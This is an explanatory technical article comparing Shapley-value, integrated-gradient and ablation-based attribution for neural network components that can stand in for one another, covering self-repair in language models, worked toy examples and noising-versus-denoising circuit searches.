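# Shapley-value and gradient-based attribution for redundant model components

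## Why components that can replace one another are hard to score

Attribution divides the credit for a neural network's output among the things that produced it. These can be inputs, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, or parts of the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers in this field attribute credit to a network's parts to find which few, out of thousands, matter for some behaviour.

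The usual test is to switch off one component at a time and measure how much the network's performance drops. When two components can do the same job, this test underrates both, because performance drops little as long as one of them is still on. Two groups of methods may help. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a component's effect over many combinations of other components being on or off. Gradient methods estimate effects from derivatives and usually need far less computation.

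### Components, ablation and patching

Most recent work on the problem concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. For each position it keeps a long vector of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, known as the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and never overwrite it. In the notation that Patrawala, Feng and colleagues use in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), layer $i$ turns the stream $x_i$ into

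$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}_i\big(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i)\big).$$

The attention part has several attention heads, which each bring in information from other positions, usually earlier ones. The MLP part is a small feed-forward network that processes each position by itself. A component is any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or, in an image network, a convolutional filter.

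After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (a step called LayerNorm or RMSNorm) and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, each logit is also nearly a sum, with one term per component, if the rescaling factor is held fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call that term the component's direct effect. It excludes any indirect effect the component has by writing something that later components use.

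Ablation measures a component's effect through both routes. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its output on another input, then runs the rest of the network. Activation patching is the version that uses another, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's output with the saved value. If the logits move from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information about the landmark. Zeroing the same component might also have removed its contribution to grammar or to the choice of English, and the experimenter could not have distinguished those effects from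 the loss of information about the landmark.

Comparing scores requires a rule that assigns a number to every state of the network. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, and let a coalition $S$ be the set of components left active while the experimenter ablates the others. The value function $v(S)$ could be the network's accuracy in that state or its logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one). The intact model has value $v(N)$ and the fully ablated model has value $v(\varnothing)$. Every score below depends on $v$, and therefore on the prompts and on what the experimenter substitutes for ablated outputs.

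### Four scores

The single-ablation effect of component $i$ is the value that the intact model loses when $i$ alone goes missing:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which takes a lot of computation when the components are small and numerous. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

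Attribution patching avoids those runs with a straight-line estimate. Write $a_i$ for the component's activation in the intact model and $a'_i$ for the activation that would replace it. The score is

$$(a_i - a'_i)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial a_i},$$

with the derivative taken at the intact model: the slope of the output with respect to the activation, times the distance the activation would move. (Kramár and colleagues write it with the opposite sign and then take absolute values; the sign here matches the single-ablation effect.) Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once on a given pair of prompts. It is exact when the output is linear in $a_i$ between the two activations, and can be far off when it is not.

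A small function shows how. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so slope times distance gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ back to 0 would cost the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to argue for integrated gradients, which look at the slope all along the way:

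$$(a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial v\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The score is the average gradient along the straight line from a baseline $a'$ to the actual values $a$, times the difference between the two. For the function above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score of $x$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path, a property called completeness.

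Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for input features. The method is harder to apply to components because early components feed later ones, whereas pixels do not feed one another. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, object that the versions made for neurons capture interactions only between neurons in nearby layers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later authors found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that the method is unique. They provide other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

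The Shapley value of $i$ is its marginal contribution, the value it adds on joining a coalition, averaged over all orders in which one could switch the components on:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three components it is 1/3 when nothing comes before $i$, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of one, and 1/3 when both others are already on. The single-ablation effect is therefore one term of this sum, the one in which everything else is present, and its weight is $1/n$. Among all ways to divide the value, the Shapley value alone satisfies four axioms:

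- Efficiency: the values of all components add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: if two components add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither, they get the same value.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, each component's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.

Ghorbani and Zou write the total as $v(N)$ alone, which agrees with the first axiom when the fully ablated network scores zero. Because of linearity, one can compute values for each prompt and then average them. There are $2^n$ coalitions, so anyone with a large network has to sample them.

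Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide the full change in output among the variables, but they can assign different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and values $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. On the straight path from the baseline to these values, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it the entire change of 1. The Shapley value is calculated by switching the variables on one at a time and averaging over the two orders. In each order, the output stays at zero until the second variable is switched on, so each variable gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

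### Two ways to hide a loss

Two components are redundant if ablating them together does more damage than the sum of their single-ablation effects. Redundancy can arise without any change in how the components behave. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which component C is active if A or B is active, and only C reaches the output. If either A or B is corrupted, the other still supplies the signal, so ablating one component at a time reveals C but not A or B. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run reveals all three, since either A or B is enough to bring the behaviour back.

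In this passive kind of redundancy, A and B write the same output, and ablating one doesn't change what the other writes. The ablation has no effect because something downstream needs only one of them. Sharing an output isn't enough to hide a component's effect. If two heads each add 1 to a logit and nothing later depends on them, removing one lowers the logit by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2 (ignoring rescaling), so the single-ablation effects are correct.

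Self-repair is a different process, in which a later component changes its output after an earlier one is ablated and restores part of the lost effect. The responding component must be downstream because information only flows forward within one run of the network. It may be a backup, which contributes little in the intact model and more when another component is ablated, or it may be a component that normally counteracts the earlier one and now has less to counteract.

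*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to distinguish erasure from backup. The output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, and in the intact model $x$ equals the input $u$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is zero whether or not one ablates $x$. Under backup, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when ablation sets $x$ to zero, so $y$ equals $u$ either way. The single-ablation effect is therefore zero in both cases, even though $x$ produces all of the intact model's output under backup and has no net effect on it under erasure.

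### The Hydra effect

The first documented backups were attention heads in GPT-2 small, on one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behavior during factual recall among whole layers of a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset as prompts, with the answer cut off. A typical prompt stops just before naming the sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

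They measured every attention and MLP layer in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely token. The second was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 alternative prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop from ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, because ablation removes the direct effect and can also break later computations.

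After each ablation, they recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 in their opening example, attention layer 20 contributed considerably more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers, which lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, now lowered it less. Over the full dataset, the ablated layer's direct effect was most closely related to the subsequent compensation at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Around the middle layers, the increased attention contribution and the weaker MLP suppression together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

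The name "Hydra effect" suggests new heads growing where old ones were cut off, which describes the earlier layers better than the later ones. At layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers reducing their opposing effect. The study also ruled out a then-current explanation that self-repair comes from dropout, the practice of disabling random units during training, because this model was trained without it. It remained unclear why a network would be robust to damage it never meets in use. The paper's conjecture is that training itself may occasionally break components.

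### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a heavy intervention, and Counterfact is a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text. Their main run covered one million tokens of the Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained, with the one-billion-parameter Pythia; they repeated the measurements on other sizes of Pythia, on GPT-2 and on Llama. They define

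$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2. The change in direct effect is about −0.5, so self-repair comes to $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. Ablating the same head could hurt the model's prediction by nearly the head's full direct effect on one token, make no difference on the next, and improve the prediction on others. The data did not support a rule such as "late heads recover 70%", and the authors doubted that any single mechanism explained all of the self-repair.

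Two mechanisms stood out. The less expected was the final rescaling. The model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length, and removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no other components after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

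Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Ablating the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so 0.19 of the 0.5 is restored even though no other component has changed its output. This explains why even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B appear repaired. The strength of the effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on about 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with outputs from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

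Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at about 30%. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe it in one place as a fraction of the head's direct effect and in another as an upper figure for the fraction of self-repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to reduce the effect of extreme values, and they call the result directional rather than precise.

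The other mechanism involves a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$. Ablating the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled.

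How much this harms a search for important components is debatable. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one stays visible even if its measured effect shrinks greatly. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that if a backup restores 0.7 of an effect, the remaining 0.3 may still stand out. This argument holds for finding the main components on broad text. It is weaker for borderline components, because some heads get more repair than others, and it fails on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

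### What later work changed

Work from 2026 has confirmed the phenomenon but changed the explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the earlier conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the signal of one or two decisive neurons. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should respond only after the signal has weakened past some point. In most cases, the response instead followed a straight line. The slope was reliable for 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, and 52 of those opposed the decisive neurons. On this reading, most "repair" is opposition already present in the intact model, which fades along with the signal it opposes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, compared with 30% in the earlier work,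 but the tasks and the quantities measured differ too much for a direct comparison. They also chose candidate directions with a visible link to words for truth and falsehood, so 52 in 81 is not an estimate of how common opposition is in general.

Some kind of opposition is certainly common even without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, each layer in five of seven model families partly reverses what the layer just before it wrote. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, yet it has well-documented self-repair, so reversal between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

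The size of the undercount also varies with the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for about 0.55 logits, so it did slightly better than before the ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38 logits. A researcher who relied on the single-ablation effect would conclude that the small model's retrieval heads do nothing or are slightly harmful. The comparison uses one task and interpolates between ablation settings, but the gap between the two models is wide.

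*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some scores cannot separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It constructs a model in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect of zero. Any score computed only from those three quantities is therefore the same for both components. This includes the single-ablation effect itself and attribution patching. The Shapley value also uses coalitions that lack the primary component, which is the one that performs the function in the intact model. Integrated gradients similarly use gradients taken while the primary is weakened, if their path weakens it along with the other components.

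Identifying a backup component does not settle how to divide the credit. McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the circuits that compensate once that layer is removed. Averaging over coalitions assigns each component a number, but any credit it assigns to a backup is for work that the backup does not do in the intact model. If compensation makes a measured effect too small, which score restores the missing credit, and which component receives it?

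## Two interchangeable components, worked out by hand

The smallest network that raises this question has two components, a primary $a$ and a backup $b$. Let the fully ablated model score 0 and the intact model 1. With only $a$ active the model still scores 1. With only $b$ active it scores $r$, the share of $a$'s effect that $b$ restores, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{a\})=1,\qquad v(\{b\})=r,\qquad v(\{a,b\})=1.$$

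Ablating $a$ in the intact model leaves only $b$, so the single-ablation effect of $a$ is $1-r$. Ablating $b$ leaves only $a$, so the single-ablation effect of $b$ is $1-1=0$ for any $r$.

There are only two orders in which to switch the components on. If $a$ comes first, it adds 1 and $b$ adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, it adds $r$ and leaves $1-r$ for $a$ to add. The averages are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[1+(1-r)\big]=1-\tfrac r2,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12\big[0+r\big]=\tfrac r2.$$

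| Share restored, $r$ | Single-ablation effect of $a$ | Single-ablation effect of $b$ | Shapley value of $a$ | Shapley value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Self-repair hides an amount $r$ of $a$'s effect. Averaging restores half of it to $a$'s score and adds the other half to $b$'s. With $r=0.7$, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda take from the Hydra study, $a$'s score rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and $b$'s rises from 0 to 0.35.

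Whether 0.65 is a good correction depends on the purpose. For describing what $a$ does in the intact model, where $b$ adds nothing, the right scores are 1 and 0, the contributions when $a$ is added first. Someone who wants to know how much $b$ could supply without $a$ needs $r$, which is $b$'s contribution when it is added first. The Shapley value averages the two orders.

### A standby and a partner get the same score

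The bottom row of the table illustrates the usual argument for Shapley values. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes two representations that play an identical and critical role when the model needs only one of them. Removing one at a time gives each a score of zero, even though both matter. Their Shapley values are equal and positive.

Two different networks can produce the same four values. In the backup version of McGrath and colleagues' toy model, $b$ writes nothing until the experimenter sets $a$ to zero. In a second network, $a$ and $b$ each write 1 all the time, and a later step caps their sum at 1. Both networks score 0 with both components ablated and 1 in every other state. Any score that uses only these four values must therefore treat a dormant backup and an equal partner alike, and the symmetry axiom forces the Shapley value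 to give each component 1/2. Telling the networks apart requires looking inside the intact run, where $b$ writes 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

The Shapley value distinguishes backup from erasure, the other version of the toy model, in which $b$ cancels $a$. With the input set to 1, the erasure model scores 1 with $a$ alone and 0 in the other three states. The Shapley value of $a$ is again 1/2, and that of $b$ is $-1/2$. Ablating $b$ alone also distinguishes the two versions, since the effect is 0 under backup and $-1$ under erasure.

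### Credit thins as copies multiply

With $m$ fully interchangeable components, the model scores 1 as long as at least one is active. In any order, the first component adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Each component comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/m$. Ablating a single component has no effect when $m > 1$.

Real copies are rarely perfect, and *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives a softer version of redundancy. A coalition's value is $1-\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_i)$, the chance that at least one member succeeds if each succeeds independently with probability $p_i$. When all $m$ components have the same probability $p$, the effect of ablating one is $p(1-p)^{m-1}$ and its Shapley value is $\big(1-(1-p)^m\big)/m$. For ten components with $p=1/2$, these are about 0.001 and 0.1. Single ablation therefore gives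 each component about a hundredth of its Shapley value, even though no component is reliable by itself.

Shapley values can still mislead someone who ranks components, because they divide a redundant group's credit among its members. Suppose ten interchangeable heads together supply 1.0 logit, and an eleventh head, which nothing can replace, supplies 0.2. The eleventh ranks first with 0.2, while each of the others gets 0.1. A cut-off at 0.15 would discard all ten interchangeable heads, which together supply 1.0 of the 1.2 logits.

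The scores also depend on how the experimenter divides the network. Two interchangeable components get 1/2 each. If the second is a pair of heads, either of which can do the full job, scoring the heads separately makes three copies. The first component's score then drops to 1/3, although the component itself has not changed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a whole group can be defined as a single player. A group containing all the copies would then receive the full 1, but the experimenter would have to know which components belong together.

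The Banzhaf value, which *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) considers alongside the Shapley value, gives every coalition of the other components the same weight. The two values agree for two components, but the Banzhaf value shrinks faster as copies are added. With ten copies, only one of the 512 coalitions of the other nine is empty, so each copy gets 1/512. All ten together get about 0.02, which can fall short of the total because Banzhaf values need not add up to it.

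### Shapley values as a sum of interactions

The half that $b$ receives comes from a general rule. Let $L(M)=v(N)-v(N\setminus M)$ be the loss from ablating a set $M$ of components together. The interaction of a set $T$ is the part of its loss that the losses of its smaller subsets do not account for:

$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}L(A).$$

For a single component this is the single-ablation effect. For a pair it is the joint loss minus the two separate losses, so it is positive when the two are redundant. Gong and colleagues define interactions in the same way, with changes in all the logits in place of a single number. In the backup game,

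$$I_{\{a\}}=1-r,\qquad I_{\{b\}}=0,\qquad I_{\{a,b\}}=1-(1-r)-0=r.$$

The missing credit is exactly the interaction between the two components.

Adding the interactions back up recovers the value of every coalition. The value $v(S)$ equals $v(\varnothing)$ plus $I_T$ for each set $T$ that has at least one member in $S$. This makes any value function a weighted sum of simple games in which the members of some set $T$ are interchangeable copies. In each simple game a member gets $1/|T|$, by the argument above, and the linearity axiom allows one to add the games:

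$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I_T}{|T|}.$$

The single-ablation effect keeps only the first term, $I_{\{i\}}$. The Shapley value adds half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. If there are no interactions, the two scores are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky overlook this when they claim to prove that leave-one-out values, their name for single-ablation effects, are never Shapley values outside a degenerate case. Their own construction for attention flow is a game without interactions, so the two are equal there.

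Testing pairs does not always reveal redundancy. With three interchangeable components, ablating any one or two leaves performance unchanged, so all the interactions are zero except the three-way one, which is 1. An experimenter who ablated every pair would find no sign that any of the three mattered.

Game theorists usually build the sum starting from the empty coalition instead. The economist John Harsanyi defined a coalition's dividend as the value it creates beyond what its smaller coalitions create. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) lays out, each simple game in this version has value 1 only when every member of its set is present, and the Shapley value again splits each dividend equally among the members. The dividends of the backup game are 1 for $a$, $r$ for $b$ and $-r$ for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally gives $1-r/2$ for $a$ and $r/2$ for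 $b$, as before. The first term for each component is now the value it adds when it joins an empty coalition, not the loss when it leaves a full one.

Equal splitting is a convention. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the whole family of rules that divide each dividend according to some set of weights. All of these rules distribute the same total. Assigning the pair's $-r$ entirely to $b$ gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0, so the primary keeps everything it does in the intact model. Assigning it entirely to $a$ gives $1-r$ and $r$. The halfway point comes from two requirements on the scoring rule, not from anything in the network. The first is that components with the same effect on every coalition get the same score, and the second is linearity, which extends the first requirement to components whose effects differ.

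A researcher looking for backups may not want to halve the interaction between components, as the Shapley value does. Gong and colleagues show that removing a primary set changes another component's ablation effect by the full sum of that component's interactions with the set. For $b$ this change is $r$, twice its Shapley value. To measure it, the researcher has to name the primary set first.

### One function for both scores

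So far single ablation looks like a measurement and the Shapley value like a piece of game theory. Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension, from 1972, turns both into gradients of one function. Give each component $j$ a probability $x_j$ of being active, independently of the others. The extension is the expected value of the resulting random coalition:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j).$$

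In the backup game,

$$f(x_a,x_b)=x_a+r\,x_b-r\,x_a x_b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_a}=1-r\,x_b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_b}=r(1-x_a).$$

At the intact model both probabilities are 1, and the gradient is $(1-r,\,0)$, the pair of single-ablation effects. At the fully ablated model it is $(1,\,r)$, what each component adds when it comes first. Between these corners runs the diagonal, on which both probabilities equal some $t$. Averaging the gradient along it gives

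$$\int_0^1(1-rt)\,dt=1-\tfrac r2,\qquad \int_0^1 r(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac r2,$$

which are the Shapley values.

This works for any number of components. Write $g_i(t)$ for the derivative with respect to $x_i$ on the diagonal, and group the coalitions by their size $s$. The result is equivalent to the closed form in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

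$$g_i(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\sum_{|C|=s,\;i\notin C}\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The expected marginal contribution of $i$ depends on the probability $t$ with which every other component joins. At $t=1$, it is what $i$ adds when all the others are present. At $t=1/2$, all coalitions have equal weight, as in the Banzhaf value. Integrating over $t$ gives the Shapley weights, because $\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt=s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$. The Shapley value can therefore be sampled, as *DU-Shapley* (2023) explains, by drawing $t$ at random between 0 and 1, drawing a coalition with that inclusion probability, and recording what $i$ adds to it.

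With Owen's function, it matters whether one takes the gradient at a single state of the network or averages it over many states. It makes little difference whether one describes the calculation in terms of games or gradients.

### Why integrated gradients can still disagree

Integrated gradients also average a gradient along a diagonal. Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann-Shapley method for dividing the cost of continuous demands, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes out the equivalence. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that applying the Aumann-Shapley method to Owen's function gives the Shapley value.

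A real network matches Owen's function at the corners, where every component is fully on or off, but can differ from it anywhere in between. In Owen's function, $x_b=0.5$ means averaging the outcomes of runs in which $b$ is fully on half the time and fully off the other half. Integrated gradients instead put half of $b$'s activation into a single run.

A network outputs $\min(1,2x+y)$, where $x$ and $y$ each have a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Along the straight path between these values, both variables equal $t$ and the output is $3t$ until it reaches its cap at $t=1/3$. The slopes in $x$ and $y$ are 2 and 1 before the cap and zero after it, so integrated gradients give $x$ a score of $2\times\frac13=\frac23$ and $y$ a score of $\frac13$. The Shapley value uses only the outputs at the corners, where each variable is either 0 or 1. Either variable alone brings the output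 to 1, so each gets $\frac12$. At the midpoint of the path, the network's output is already 1, while Owen's function, $x+y-xy$, is only 0.75.

Neither division is a mistake. Integrated gradients give $x$ twice as much credit because the output rises twice as fast with $x$ as with $y$ wherever it still changes. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this difference because even the weaker variable is sufficient on its own. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the two methods by cutting each variable into small slices that can switch on separately. As the slices get finer, the paths traced by random orders concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley values of the slices, summed for each variable, approach the integrated gradients. In the example above, cutting $x$ and $y$ into three slices each already moves the split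 from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.35.

The two methods also satisfy different axioms. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, symmetry and some weaker conditions. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, each variable's credit is proportional to its size. The Shapley value computed with a baseline instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that raising a variable that can only increase the output never lowers its score. Their example is $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, where the total is 216. Integrated gradients split it five to one, into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

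Their other example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the same values, contains an error. They give Shapley values of 2.5 and $-1.5$, which result from leaving an absent variable out of the minimum. But their own definition sets an absent variable to its baseline value of zero, which gives each variable a Shapley value of 0.5. The same problem can arise with components, because zeroing a component's output and removing its influence in some other way can produce different games.

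Sun and Sundararajan prove when the disagreement disappears. The two methods agree for every choice of start and end point only if the function is multilinear (no variable multiplies itself), apart from added terms that each depend on one variable. This has a direct meaning for self-repair. Put a dial on each component's output, running from 0 for ablated to 1 for intact, and let $h(x_a)$ be what $b$ writes when $a$'s dial stands at $x_a$. The output is

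$$F(x_a,x_b)=x_a+x_b\,h(x_a),\qquad h(0)=r,\quad h(1)=0.$$

Integrated gradients assign $b$ the average value of $h$ between 0 and 1, and assign $a$ the rest. If $b$ responds linearly, so that $h=r(1-x_a)$, then $F$ is Owen's function and $b$ gets $r/2$, its Shapley value. If $b$ contributes nothing until $a$ has lost 90% of its strength and then switches on sharply, it gets only $0.1r$. Its Shapley value is still $r/2$, because that depends only on the values of $F$ at the corners, which have not changed.

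The shape of the response also changes what a gradient at the intact model measures. With the straight line, the slope for $a$ is $1-r$, the same as its single-ablation effect. With the sharp switch, $h$ is flat near the intact model and the slope is 1, so attribution patching would give $a$ full credit but actual ablation would not. If the straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues mostly found are typical, integrated gradients and Shapley values should be close for this kind of self-repair. They may not be close under saturation, as in $\min(1,2x+y)$. The results of circuit-finding methods that use integrated gradients therefore depend on the choice of path as well as the baseline.

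### Joining first and joining last

Researchers have long measured both ends of the diagonal, under the names noising and denoising. Noising, the activation-patching form of single ablation, places a corrupted activation in a clean run and measures what the component adds when it joins last. Denoising places a clean activation in a corrupted run and measures what the component adds when it joins first. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests what is sufficient to restore it.

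With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the two measurements. This average does not distinguish components that can replace each other from components that only work together. Suppose two components together produce a value of 1 under one of three rules: both are required (AND), either suffices (OR), or each adds half.

| Rule | Joining last (noising) | Joining first (denoising) | Shapley value |
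|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With more than two components, a component's scores from joining first and last are no longer enough to determine its Shapley value. Each of $m$ interchangeable copies scores 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins last. The average of these two scores is 1/2 for any $m$, so the copies' averages add up to $m/2$ rather than the total of 1.

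Denoising also differs from the coalition game when one component reads another's output, because a clean activation reflects the clean computation upstream of it. In a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation raises the logit for "Prize" again even though the head remains corrupted. In the coalition game, the neuron would recompute its output from corrupted inputs and restore nothing.

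For a dormant backup, the discrepancy is reversed. The backup wrote nothing in the clean run, so pasting its clean activation into a corrupted run restores nothing, whereas a backup left to respond on its own would restore $r$. Equal partners do write in the clean run, so denoising finds both. Denoising with saved activations can therefore distinguish an equal partner from a dormant backup, but not a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, which is consistent with Gong and colleagues' impossibility proof for intact-model scores.

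Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare noising and denoising to find OR-like paths. They search for circuits, the small sets of connections (edges) that carry out a task, and treat the edges from several components into one later component as a gate. Besides AND and OR gates, they define ADDER gates, in which the inputs contribute separately, as in the last row of the table. Noising finds all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all those of OR and ADDER gates, so they run both searches and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

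They first test three search methods on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each write 1. For the OR gate, the output is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the two. Under noising:

- ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough, drops the first head it tries and then has to keep the second. Its result depends on the search order.
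- EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges, also keeps one head, and the mask's starting values determine which.
- EAP, which is attribution patching applied to edges, finds neither, since at $x=2$ the output is flat.

Denoising starts at $x=0$, where the slope is 1, and all three methods find both heads. The results reverse for the AND gate.

The combined search runs both interventions for each method. ACDC adds an edge's effects in the clean and corrupted runs and compares the sum with its threshold, EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and EdgePruning averages two separately trained masks. This increases computation by a constant factor, whereas the computation needed to try every combination of edges would grow exponentially with the number of edges.

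Chen and colleagues then applied the combined search to GPT-2 small on three tasks: choosing the right name in a sentence with two names, completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one, and grammatical agreement. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search hurt performance more than deleting one found by noising alone, as expected if noising misses spare paths. The difference was largest for EAP, the method that finds no OR edges under noising. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. At 1,000 edges on the name task, two ACDC circuits differed by about 22 fewer edges on average than with noising alone, and two EdgePruning circuits by about 90 fewer.

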